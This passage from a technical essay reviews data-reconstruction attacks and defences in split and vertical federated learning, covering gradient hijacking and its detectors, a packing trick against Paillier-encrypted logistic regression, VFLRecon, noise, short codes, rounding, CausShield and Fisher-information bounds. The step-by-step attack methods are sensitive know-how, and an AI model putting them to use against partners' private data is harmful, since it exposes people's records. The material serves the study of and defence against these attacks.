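In *Feature Space Hijacking Attacks against Differentially Private Split Learning*, Gawron and Stubbings (2022) found that noise from differentially private training slowed the attack, but the hijacker still reconstructed the client's data with low error.

*Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose* (Fu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a server that knows about SplitGuard can evade it. The paper's detector, Gradients Scrutinizer, checks whether records with the same label get more similar gradients than records with different labels, as they should in honest training. It sets no trap that a server could spot. It caught the attack that evaded SplitGuard, as well as plain hijacking and four other attempts at disguise.

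In *SplitOut*, Erdoğan, Tekşen and colleagues (2023) had the client briefly train a copy of the whole network on about 1% of its data. The client then uses the gradients from this training as a reference for honest ones and flags any that lie far from them. SplitOut caught 98% to 100% of attacks and raised false alarms in 0% to 14% of honest runs. Erdoğan and colleagues did not test attacks that start after a period of honest training. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) still lists these three detectors as the ways to catch a hijacking server.

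These detection methods all assume that the client has the labels, which is common in split learning. In vertical learning the bank has them, so the retailer cannot randomise labels, compare gradients by label or train the whole network itself. Semenov and colleagues left hijacking out of their work on vertical learning partly because SplitGuard can detect it, but a retailer without labels could not use SplitGuard as designed. It could perhaps check whether the gradients fall into groups, since gradients from honest training often reveal the labels, but how well that would work is an open question.

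### An attack that uses the labels

*URVFL* (Yao, Li and colleagues) adds labels to the hijacking attack. The attacker trains its encoder and decoder in advance, and its discriminator sorts embeddings by label as well as by origin. The match is more precise because the attacker aligns customers who repaid with similar customers who also repaid. The false gradients therefore also depend on the labels, as honest ones do. SplitGuard and Gradients Scrutinizer both failed to flag the attack.

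The tests used two tabular datasets, one on credit card clients and one on internet-connected devices, and three image datasets. Each side held half the features. The attacker also had both sides' features and the labels for a separate set of records a tenth the size of the training set. For the credit data, this means the bank would have to obtain the private columns of 1,909 people.

The table shows the mean squared error. SDAR is the passive attack that trains a substitute for the bottom model.

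| Attack | Steers training | Credit | Devices | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No | 0.91 | 1.85 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| SDAR | No | 0.53 | 1.61 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Generator attack (earlier version) | Yes | 0.97 | 2.23 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Hijacking | Yes | 0.50 | 1.58 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Hijacking, client uses SplitGuard | Yes | 0.79 | 1.69 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.31 |
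| *URVFL* | Yes | 0.42 | 1.38 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The tabular data were scaled so that always guessing each column's average gives an error of about 1. Every attack on the device data did worse than that, so even the lowest error there is not evidence of a leak. On the credit data, the best attack cut the error from guessing the average by a little over half. The attacks worked much better on images. On CIFAR-10, guessing the average colour would give an error of about 0.25, and a variant that trains all the attacker's networks at once reduced it to 0.018.

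The attacker also needs to know roughly what kind of model the retailer uses. When the real bottom model was convolutional and the attacker's encoder was a plain fully connected network, the error on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.03 to 0.25, no better than guessing. With examples from a different image collection, the error was between 0.17 and 0.19.

The failure of the two detectors is a little less alarming than it sounds. Gradients Scrutinizer gave unstable scores and did not work at all on the credit data, where 77% of the customers have the same label. SplitOut, which was not tested, might do better because the attack's gradients still differ from honest ones in length. On the tables they were longer on average and their lengths varied more, while on the larger image collections they were shorter and their lengths varied less. *URVFL* suggests that a passive party could learn the normal lengths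 by first training on public data. To do this, a retailer would need a public table with both companies' columns and the labels.

### Would a business partner do this?

Most research on feature attacks assumes that the active party follows the protocol but tries to infer private data from what it receives. *CausShield* (2026), a recent defence for vertical learning, describes this assumption as widely used. It seems reasonable for two companies under contract. Sending false gradients is a deliberate breach, and the retailer can keep every gradient it receives as evidence. If the bank instead trains a decoder on embeddings it received legitimately, the retailer has no evidence to find.

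Steering the training probably does little harm to the bank's own project. Embeddings that can be turned back into records also contain most of what a loan model needs, so the bank can separately train a proper top model on them. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek tested a related case, in which the server trained the client's network on random labels. A simple classifier trained on the resulting embeddings was 91.5% accurate on handwritten digits, against 92.1% after honest training. The retailer therefore could not rely on poor final accuracy as a sign of the attack. Pasquini and colleagues note that the server can also prolong the training until the attack has worked, because clients depend on it for reports of progress.

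Steering may not gain the bank enough to be worth the risk. Yang and colleagues gave a passive attacker similar records but no queries, and it reached a structural similarity of 0.89 on CIFAR-10. The best steered attack in *URVFL* reached 0.81. The scores aren't directly comparable because the bottom models differed, but they show that a bank with good auxiliary data may not need to cheat. On the credit data, steering reduced the error only from 0.53 to 0.42.

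I worry more about attackers who have no contract to lose, such as an employee acting alone or an intruder who controls the bank's servers. They would still need auxiliary data, and some partners have plenty of it. Jeter and colleagues give the example of a central hospital that trains a model with a specialist clinic and already holds the clinic's measurements for some of the shared patients.

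## What protection do encryption, noise and altered embeddings give?

In most of the earlier attacks, the bank could read every embedding the retailer sent. Encryption is the obvious remedy, and FATE, an open-source framework from the Chinese online bank WeBank, uses it for vertical logistic regression.

### Encrypted logistic regression

The usual tool is additively homomorphic encryption. It lets someone who cannot read a set of encrypted numbers add them together, or multiply them by numbers of their own, and get a valid encrypted result. Hu and colleagues describe a protocol that uses the Paillier cryptosystem, a popular version. For each batch of customers it works like this:

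1. The retailer encrypts z for each customer with a key that only it can undo, and sends the results to the bank.
2. The bank multiplies each encrypted z by its own features for that customer and adds up the products. This gives it one encrypted total for each of its features.
3. The bank subtracts a secret random number from each total and sends the totals to the retailer.
4. The retailer decrypts the totals and returns them. The random numbers keep it from learning the real ones.
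5. The bank undoes the subtraction and adds the part that comes from its own features and labels. It now has the gradient for its own weights.

Paillier cannot compute a sigmoid, so the protocol approximates it with the straight line 1/2 + t/4. For the loan applicant with a total of 0.8, this gives 0.70 instead of 0.69. Encryption also makes the messages much longer. With a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes 4,096 bits instead of the usual 32.

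The bank never sees an unencrypted z, but it can often work out z from the totals. Suppose it holds two features and the batch contains two customers, whose records at the bank are (1, 2) and (3, 1). The retailer's values for them are 0.6 and −0.2. The bank's totals are 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the first feature and 1.2 − 0.2 = 1 for the second, so it has two equations:

z₁ + 3z₂ = 0
2z₁ + z₂ = 1.

The only solution is z₁ = 0.6 and z₂ = −0.2. This is the first step of Hu and colleagues' single-feature attack, described earlier. It needs a batch with no more customers than the bank has features, and even then it can fail on real tables. For example, if two customers have identical records at the bank, the bank learns only the sum of their z values.

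Larger batches stop this attack unless the bank has enough features; for a batch of 256 customers, it would need 256. A malicious bank can get around this limit by inventing extra columns of random numbers for its customers and computing encrypted totals for those too. The retailer expects a fixed number of totals and would refuse to decrypt more, so the bank packs several into one. To pack 12 and 34, for example, it could send an encrypted 340,012 and split the decrypted number before the last four digits.

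A 2,048-bit key leaves room for 31 totals of 64 bits each, so the largest batch the bank can attack grows 31-fold. Nine features would then be enough to attack a batch of 256. The random numbers in step 3 hide the packing from the retailer. If the retailer doesn't know how many features the bank has, the bank can also claim to have more, so the batch size hardly matters.

After either attack, the bank has the z values it would have received without encryption, so the infinite-solutions theorem and the earlier attacks on unencrypted messages both apply.

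The retailer can use the same method on the bank's labels. From its own gradient it gets the value t − 2y for each customer, where t is the total score and the label y is 1 or −1. As long as t stays between −2 and 2, the sign of this value reveals the label. t is usually in this range early in training because the weights start at or near zero. In a test on handwritten digits, the retailer's guesses were all correct for several passes through the data. Hu and colleagues tested only this label attack, and their evidence for the feature attack is a proof.

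### Learning from one's own updates

Encrypting the embeddings does nothing against an attacker who doesn't use them. Zhu, Chen and colleagues, in *Vulnerabilities of Data Protection in Vertical Federated Learning Training and Countermeasures*, present an attack of this kind called VFLRecon. The attacker follows the protocol and uses only what it sees while training its own bottom model:

1. It takes about 1,000 complete records, with both companies' features and the labels, and trains its own copy of the whole joint model on them.
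2. At each step, it notes how its bottom model's weights and outputs change and what gradient comes back.
3. It trains another network to predict the other company's features from these notes and its own features.
4. During the real training, it feeds the same kind of notes into that network.

On a dataset of online ad clicks, the attack's mean squared error was 0.05 with encryption and 0.07 without. A network that predicted the other company's features from the attacker's own features alone had an error of 0.19. The attack's average error over six datasets was 0.03 with encryption and 0.04 without.

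These results are surprisingly good. The attacker's copy and the real model learn separately, so a network trained on the copy's updates has no obvious reason to work on the real one's. The signal is also small. On the advert data, which has two classes, the signal returned for each customer is one number, p − y, passed down through the layers of the top model. It isn't clear how this could reveal about 20 private features so accurately. Another group should reproduce the attack before anyone treats it as a general weakness of encrypted training.

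In the encrypted protocol that Zhu and colleagues describe, the bank multiplies the retailer's encrypted embedding by the weights of the top model's first layer, and the retailer helps decrypt the product. For each customer, the bank therefore gets an unencrypted mixture of the embedding's numbers, slightly altered by the retailer. If the mixture contains at least as many numbers as the embedding, it generally holds the same information. A bank with enough known records could train a decoder on the mixture.

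#### Randomising the gradients

Zhu and colleagues also propose a defence called VFLDefender, in which the party with the top model replaces each number in the gradient at the model's output with a random number of the same sign. Training still moves in roughly the right direction, but the size of each update reveals less about the customer.

| Dataset | Attack error, no defence | With VFLDefender | Attacker's own features only | Accuracy lost (points) |
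|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor signals | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Advert clicks | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.5 |

They ran the attack with the same settings as before. An attacker who added the same randomisation while training its copy might do better.

VFLDefender can protect one passive party from another, but not the retailer from the bank, because the bank holds the top model and computes the true gradient before randomising it.

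### Computing on random shares

Secure multi-party computation hides much more than encrypted embeddings do. One common form is secret sharing, which splits every private number into random pieces. Suppose the retailer wants to share the number 60, and both companies use arithmetic that wraps around to 0 after 99. The retailer draws a random number from 0 to 99, say 83, and keeps it. It sends the bank 77, because 83 + 77 = 160, which wraps around to 60. The bank can learn nothing about the 60 from the 77 alone, since any other secret was equally likely to produce it.

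To add two shared numbers, each company adds its own pieces. Multiplication takes extra messages, so this approach is slow for neural networks. Hu and colleagues mention secret sharing as an alternative to their own protocol because each party would see only random shares of the gradient throughout training. The bank would then have no totals from which to solve for z.

If the companies keep everything in shares, the bank learns only what they agree to reveal. This meets the strict cryptographic standard from the earlier section, which Liu and colleagues gave up for speed. The basic versions assume that both companies follow the protocol, so protecting against a malicious company requires further checks.

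Secure computation doesn't protect the final scores, which Luo and colleagues' attacks start from. The retailer would have to limit or alter the scores separately, for example with PRIVEE.

Many systems encrypt only some of the messages, so the retailer still has to consider what the bank can infer from the rest. VAFL, an analytic method published in November 2026, encrypts its exchanges, and its analysis covers reconstruction from the plaintext that is still visible.

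### Adding noise

The documentation of MindSpore, Huawei's machine-learning framework, warns that embeddings can be inverted. One response is to add random noise to each embedding before sending it. Differential privacy measures how much protection the noise gives.

Let M(x) be the noisy message for a customer with record x. The message is differentially private if, for any two records x and x′ that the customer might have and any set S of possible messages,

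P[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε, often called the privacy budget, limits how much more likely a message can be under one record than under another, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose the bank thinks a customer has a 30% chance of holding a loyalty card. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, one message can raise this to at most 54% or lower it to at least 14%. With ε = 10, one message could raise it to 99.99%, so the guarantee gives very little protection.

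The privacy budgets of separate messages add up. If the retailer sends 100 noisy embeddings of the same customer, each with ε = 0.1, the combined guarantee can be as weak as ε = 10.

Published values of ε often describe how well noise hides whether a person took part, rather than how well it hides their raw data. They follow the standard definition of differential privacy, which compares a dataset that includes the person with one that doesn't. Hu and colleagues point out that this is no use in vertical learning, because the companies already know who took part from matching their customer lists.

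Strong guarantees need a lot of noise. With Gaussian noise, the standard deviation for each number in the embedding is

σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where Δ is the greatest possible distance between two embeddings. If the retailer limits every embedding to length 1, Δ is 2. For ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 19, so the noise in each number is far larger than the whole embedding. Training can sometimes cope because the noise partly cancels out over many customers. A prediction for one loan applicant has no such averaging.

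#### What the noise cost in tests

In Hu and colleagues' method, each party adds Gaussian noise to its values before encrypting them, so a bank that solves the equations gets only a noisy z. Their model for telling handwritten zeros from ones had a test accuracy above 90% even at ε = 0.2.

At ε = 0.5, the noise already had a standard deviation above 10, while z stayed below 2. Averaging a customer's values over all 30 passes through the data would still leave a bank with noise of about 1.8, nearly as large as the largest possible z. The label attack's success rate fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. Hu and colleagues expected the noise to defeat the feature attack too, because that attack needs exact values, but they did not test this.

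This is a favourable case for noise because zeros and ones are very easy to tell apart. The privacy setting was also loose, with δ = 0.1, whereas researchers usually choose a δ smaller than one divided by the number of people. Hu and colleagues do not claim a formal guarantee and use ε only as a guide to the amount of noise.

Noise reduced accuracy much more in the tests by Zhu and colleagues. They used DP-SGD, which clips each training example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. At ε = 10, the models lost between 34 and 38 points of accuracy on the three datasets in the table above. At ε = 100, which guarantees almost no privacy, they still lost between 26 and 29 points. The attack did little or no better than one that used only the attacker's own features.

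Plain Gaussian noise added to the top model's output was useful only in a narrow range. On the motor data, noise with a variance of 0.001 lowered accuracy by one point and raised the attack's error from 0.01 to 0.019. A variance of 0.01 stopped the attack but lowered accuracy by 30 points. Ye and colleagues also found that the right amount of noise depended on the data, since noise that protected the Credit table did not protect Covertype.

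### Sending a few bits

A retailer can also send less. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, in *HashVFL*, reduce each number in the embedding to its sign, so the message is a short code of +1s and −1s. They add two steps to make this work:

- A normalisation layer centres each number before the retailer takes its sign. About half the customers in a batch then get +1 and half get −1, so that each bit distinguishes as many customers as possible.
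- Each class has a random target code, and the training pushes customers' codes towards the target for their class.

The sign function has no useful gradient, because a small change in the input usually doesn't change the sign. The retailer therefore passes the bank's gradient through this step unchanged.

A code of k bits can take only 2^k values, so the bank can learn at most k bits about a customer from one message, however much it knows or computes. With four bits, thousands of photographs share 16 codes. This guarantee limits only the amount of information, and a yes-or-no diagnosis takes just one bit. The bank also receives a new code each time a customer appears in training, so 30 passes with four-bit codes could reveal up to 120 bits.

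The shortest codes moderately reduced accuracy on three datasets. It fell from 76.2% to 70.8% on CIFAR-10 with four bits, from 73.6% to 69.7% on film reviews, and from 99.0% to 97.8% on handwritten digits. On a table of company bankruptcies, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 69.3%, but this is weak evidence in favour of the codes. The classes were balanced, so the unprotected model was no better than random guessing. Longer codes recovered most of the loss on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 76.1% with 32 bits.

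#### The attack on the codes

In the reconstruction test, the attacker knows the bottom model's weights and adjusts an image until the model's output matches a class's target code, with a penalty that favours smooth images. The reconstructed digits were meaningless at 4, 8 and 16 bits. Structural similarity to real images was 0.02 for digits, 0.06 for CIFAR-10 and 0.09 for faces.

The attacker did not adapt to the defence. It had no example images and started from the code for a class, so it could at best draw a typical member of that class. Qiu and colleagues outline a stronger attack but did not run it. The attacker would use a set of classifiers to infer attributes from the code, then prompt an image generator with them. The resulting picture could look convincing, but the few bits in the code would limit how specific it could be. For a retailer's table, inferring the attributes would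 be enough to cause harm, because the attributes are the private data.

Qiu and colleagues measured a distance correlation of between 0.85 and 0.90 between the real and reconstructed images, and count it as evidence that the defence worked. This needs explaining, because distance correlation is 0 for independent data and 1 for the strongest dependence, so values this high would normally point to a strong relationship.

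They also tested differential privacy on top of the codes by adding noise to each bit and taking the sign again, which flips the bit with probability ½e^(−ε/2). The table shows the accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| | No noise | ε = 10 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a bit flips | 0 | 0.3 | 18 | 30 |
| Accuracy, 4-bit code | 70.8 | 69.1 | 44.8 | 26.9 |
| Accuracy, 16-bit code | 75.0 | 74.2 | 68.7 | 47.1 |

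Longer codes seem to lose less accuracy to noise, but ε here applies to each bit. The total budget for a 16-bit code can therefore be four times that for a 4-bit code, which means a weaker privacy guarantee. Qiu and colleagues advise against adding this noise because it does almost nothing when ε is large and ruins the model when ε is small.

### Rounding to whole numbers

*Integer Is Enough* (Qiu, Pu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a milder change, in which the retailer rounds every number in the embedding to the nearest integer. This cuts each number from 32 bits to 8, making messages a quarter as long, and suits Paillier encryption, which works on integers. Rounding loses almost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with 16 numbers per image, accuracy was 75.3% without rounding, 75.7% with it and 70.1% with signs alone.

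The evidence that rounding protects private data is much weaker. Qiu and colleagues argue that rounding alone provides differential privacy. They imagine adding a little noise to the rounded number and rounding again. Usually the noise is too small to change the result, so they treat plain rounding as if it gave the same guarantee as adding the noise.

This argument fails because plain rounding is not random. If one record gives 2.4 and another gives 2.6, the first always rounds to 2 and the second to 3, so the bank can always tell them apart. The definition then holds only with δ = 1, which guarantees nothing.

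They tested attacks in which a dishonest party changes its embeddings to force a wrong prediction, but not reconstruction attacks. Rounding may do little against reconstruction. In the earlier loyalty-card example, the retailer's embeddings were sums and differences of whole numbers, so rounding would leave them unchanged and the bank would recover the loyalty-card column exactly. A bottom model with large outputs would also lose little information to rounding.

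### Removing what the prediction does not need

Noise and short codes remove useful information along with private details. *CausShield*, from June 2026, tries to separate the two. It assumes that an image contains features that determine its class, such as shape, and features that don't, such as lighting and background. The second kind varies from image to image and so helps an attacker reconstruct a particular one. The retailer's part here goes to a party that holds images, such as a clinic. Its defence has two stages:

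1. Before training, the clinic makes an altered version of each image with different colours but the same brightness pattern, which carries the shapes.
2. Before each message, it trains a copy of its bottom model for 20 to 30 steps. The training makes each number in the embedding agree between the two versions of an image, while keeping different numbers uncorrelated. A second network looks for numbers that contribute little, so that the training can make them more useful.

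The clinic then sends the new embedding. The defence needs no labels, so a passive party can use it, unlike most earlier defences of this type.

The tests used two published attacks, Unsplit and the *URVFL* attack, which steers the training with false gradients. The table shows results for the *URVFL* attack. The noise in the middle rows comes from a method by Xu and colleagues that shapes it according to how easily an attacker could invert the embedding. Error is the mean squared error per pixel value.

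| Defence | CIFAR-10: error | Similarity (SSIM) | Accuracy | ImageNet: error | Similarity (SSIM) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.017 | – | 71.8% | – | – | 63.3% |
| Weak noise | 0.029 | 0.53 | 70.8% | 0.014 | 0.61 | 59.2% |
| Medium noise | 0.042 | 0.42 | 66.7% | 0.024 | 0.46 | 55.7% |
| Strong noise | 0.053 | 0.30 | 58.3% | 0.030 | 0.40 | 49.0% |
| *CausShield* | 0.069 | 0.42 | 69.2% | 0.070 | 0.41 | 58.5% |

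*CausShield* has the highest reconstruction error and loses only a modest amount of accuracy. But its structural similarity on CIFAR-10 is the same as with medium noise, so its advantage is smaller than the error suggests. The method deliberately discards colour and keeps shape. A reconstruction with the right outline and the wrong colours would have a large error, but a person might still recognise it. The error on CIFAR-10 is about what an attacker would get by always guessing the average colour, yet the structural similarity of 0.42 suggests that some structure survives.

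Both attacks are older than the defence. An attacker who knew about *CausShield* could apply the same training to its own example images, then train a decoder on the resulting embeddings.

*CausShield* also offers a proof that its embeddings resist reconstruction, but the first theorem nearly restates the proof's assumptions. The proof assumes that the embedding reacts strongly to the irrelevant features and only weakly to the relevant ones, and the theorem concludes that the irrelevant features dominate what an attacker can recover.

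Even if the separation works perfectly, the defence keeps the features that help the prediction, and these can be the most sensitive ones, such as signs of a tumour. The method also depends on recolouring images, and there is no equivalent for a retailer's shopping table.

### Putting a number on invertibility

The infinite-solutions theorem shows that many records fit a message, but not how far apart those records are. Researchers have proposed measures to address this. The two below both start from the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the embedding changes when each private feature changes. For the single-layer model z = Wx, the Jacobian is W.

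Xu and colleagues' measure, InvLoss, is the smallest error any attacker could achieve on a given record. As *CausShield* describes it, the Jacobian shows which directions in the data affect the embedding most. An attacker who recovers the k strongest directions is left with an error of roughly the squared length of the record's component in the remaining directions. This resembles the earlier formula for the minimum-norm attack, where the error came from the directions the equations left free. Because this estimate is an upper bound on the best attacker's error, a small value can show a retailer that an embedding leaks, but a large value doesn't prove that it is safe.

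A retailer needs a lower bound on any attacker's reconstruction error. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) derives one from Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of a message changes when the private record changes slightly. If the retailer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the total information about a record is the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian, divided by σ². F is this total divided by d, the number of private features.

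For an attacker whose guesses are right on average for every possible record, the mean squared error per feature is at least 1/F. Real attackers use prior knowledge, which pulls their guesses towards typical values. For them, averaged over customers, the bound becomes

error per feature ≥ 1 / (F + P),

where F is now also an average over customers, and P measures how much the attacker already knows from the distribution of the data. P is large when the values cluster tightly.

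Suppose the retailer has two features that follow independent bell curves with variance 1, and sends z = x₁ + 2x₂ plus noise with variance 1. The bank's best guess before it receives the message has an error of 1 per feature. The total information is 1² + 2² = 5, so F is 2.5 per feature, and P is 1 for these bell curves. The bound is therefore 1/3.5, or about 0.29, and no attacker can get an error below it. The best possible attack has an error of 0.58, so the bound understates the protection in this example.

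The bound treats the bottom model as known, so it also covers a bank that has stolen the weights or trained a good substitute. It holds regardless of the bank's computing power. It also doesn't rely on guesses about how future attackers will adapt, which are the main weakness of the experiments on altered embeddings.

But it relies on conditions that many deployments don't meet:

- The message must be random. Without noise σ is 0, the information is infinite and the bound falls to zero. The basic protocol, whose embeddings are exact, gets no protection from it.
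- The data must have a smooth distribution. A column of 0s and 1s does not, so the version for attackers with prior knowledge does not cover the columns that Ye and colleagues recovered.
- The attacker's knowledge must be in P. A bank that also knows a customer's income has a narrower range of plausible deposits, so the retailer would have to calculate P from the distribution given the bank's own features.
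- The retailer must count every message. If it adds fresh noise each time, the information from separate messages adds up, and 100 messages about the same customer can carry 100 times as much as one.

The average can also hide a serious leak. Suppose the retailer has 100 independent features, each with variance 1, and the message carries information of 100 about one of them and none about the rest. F is then 1, so the bound guarantees an average error of at least 0.5 per feature, and the actual average is 0.99. Yet the bank can estimate the exposed feature with an error of 0.01. A retailer should therefore calculate the bound separately for each sensitive column.
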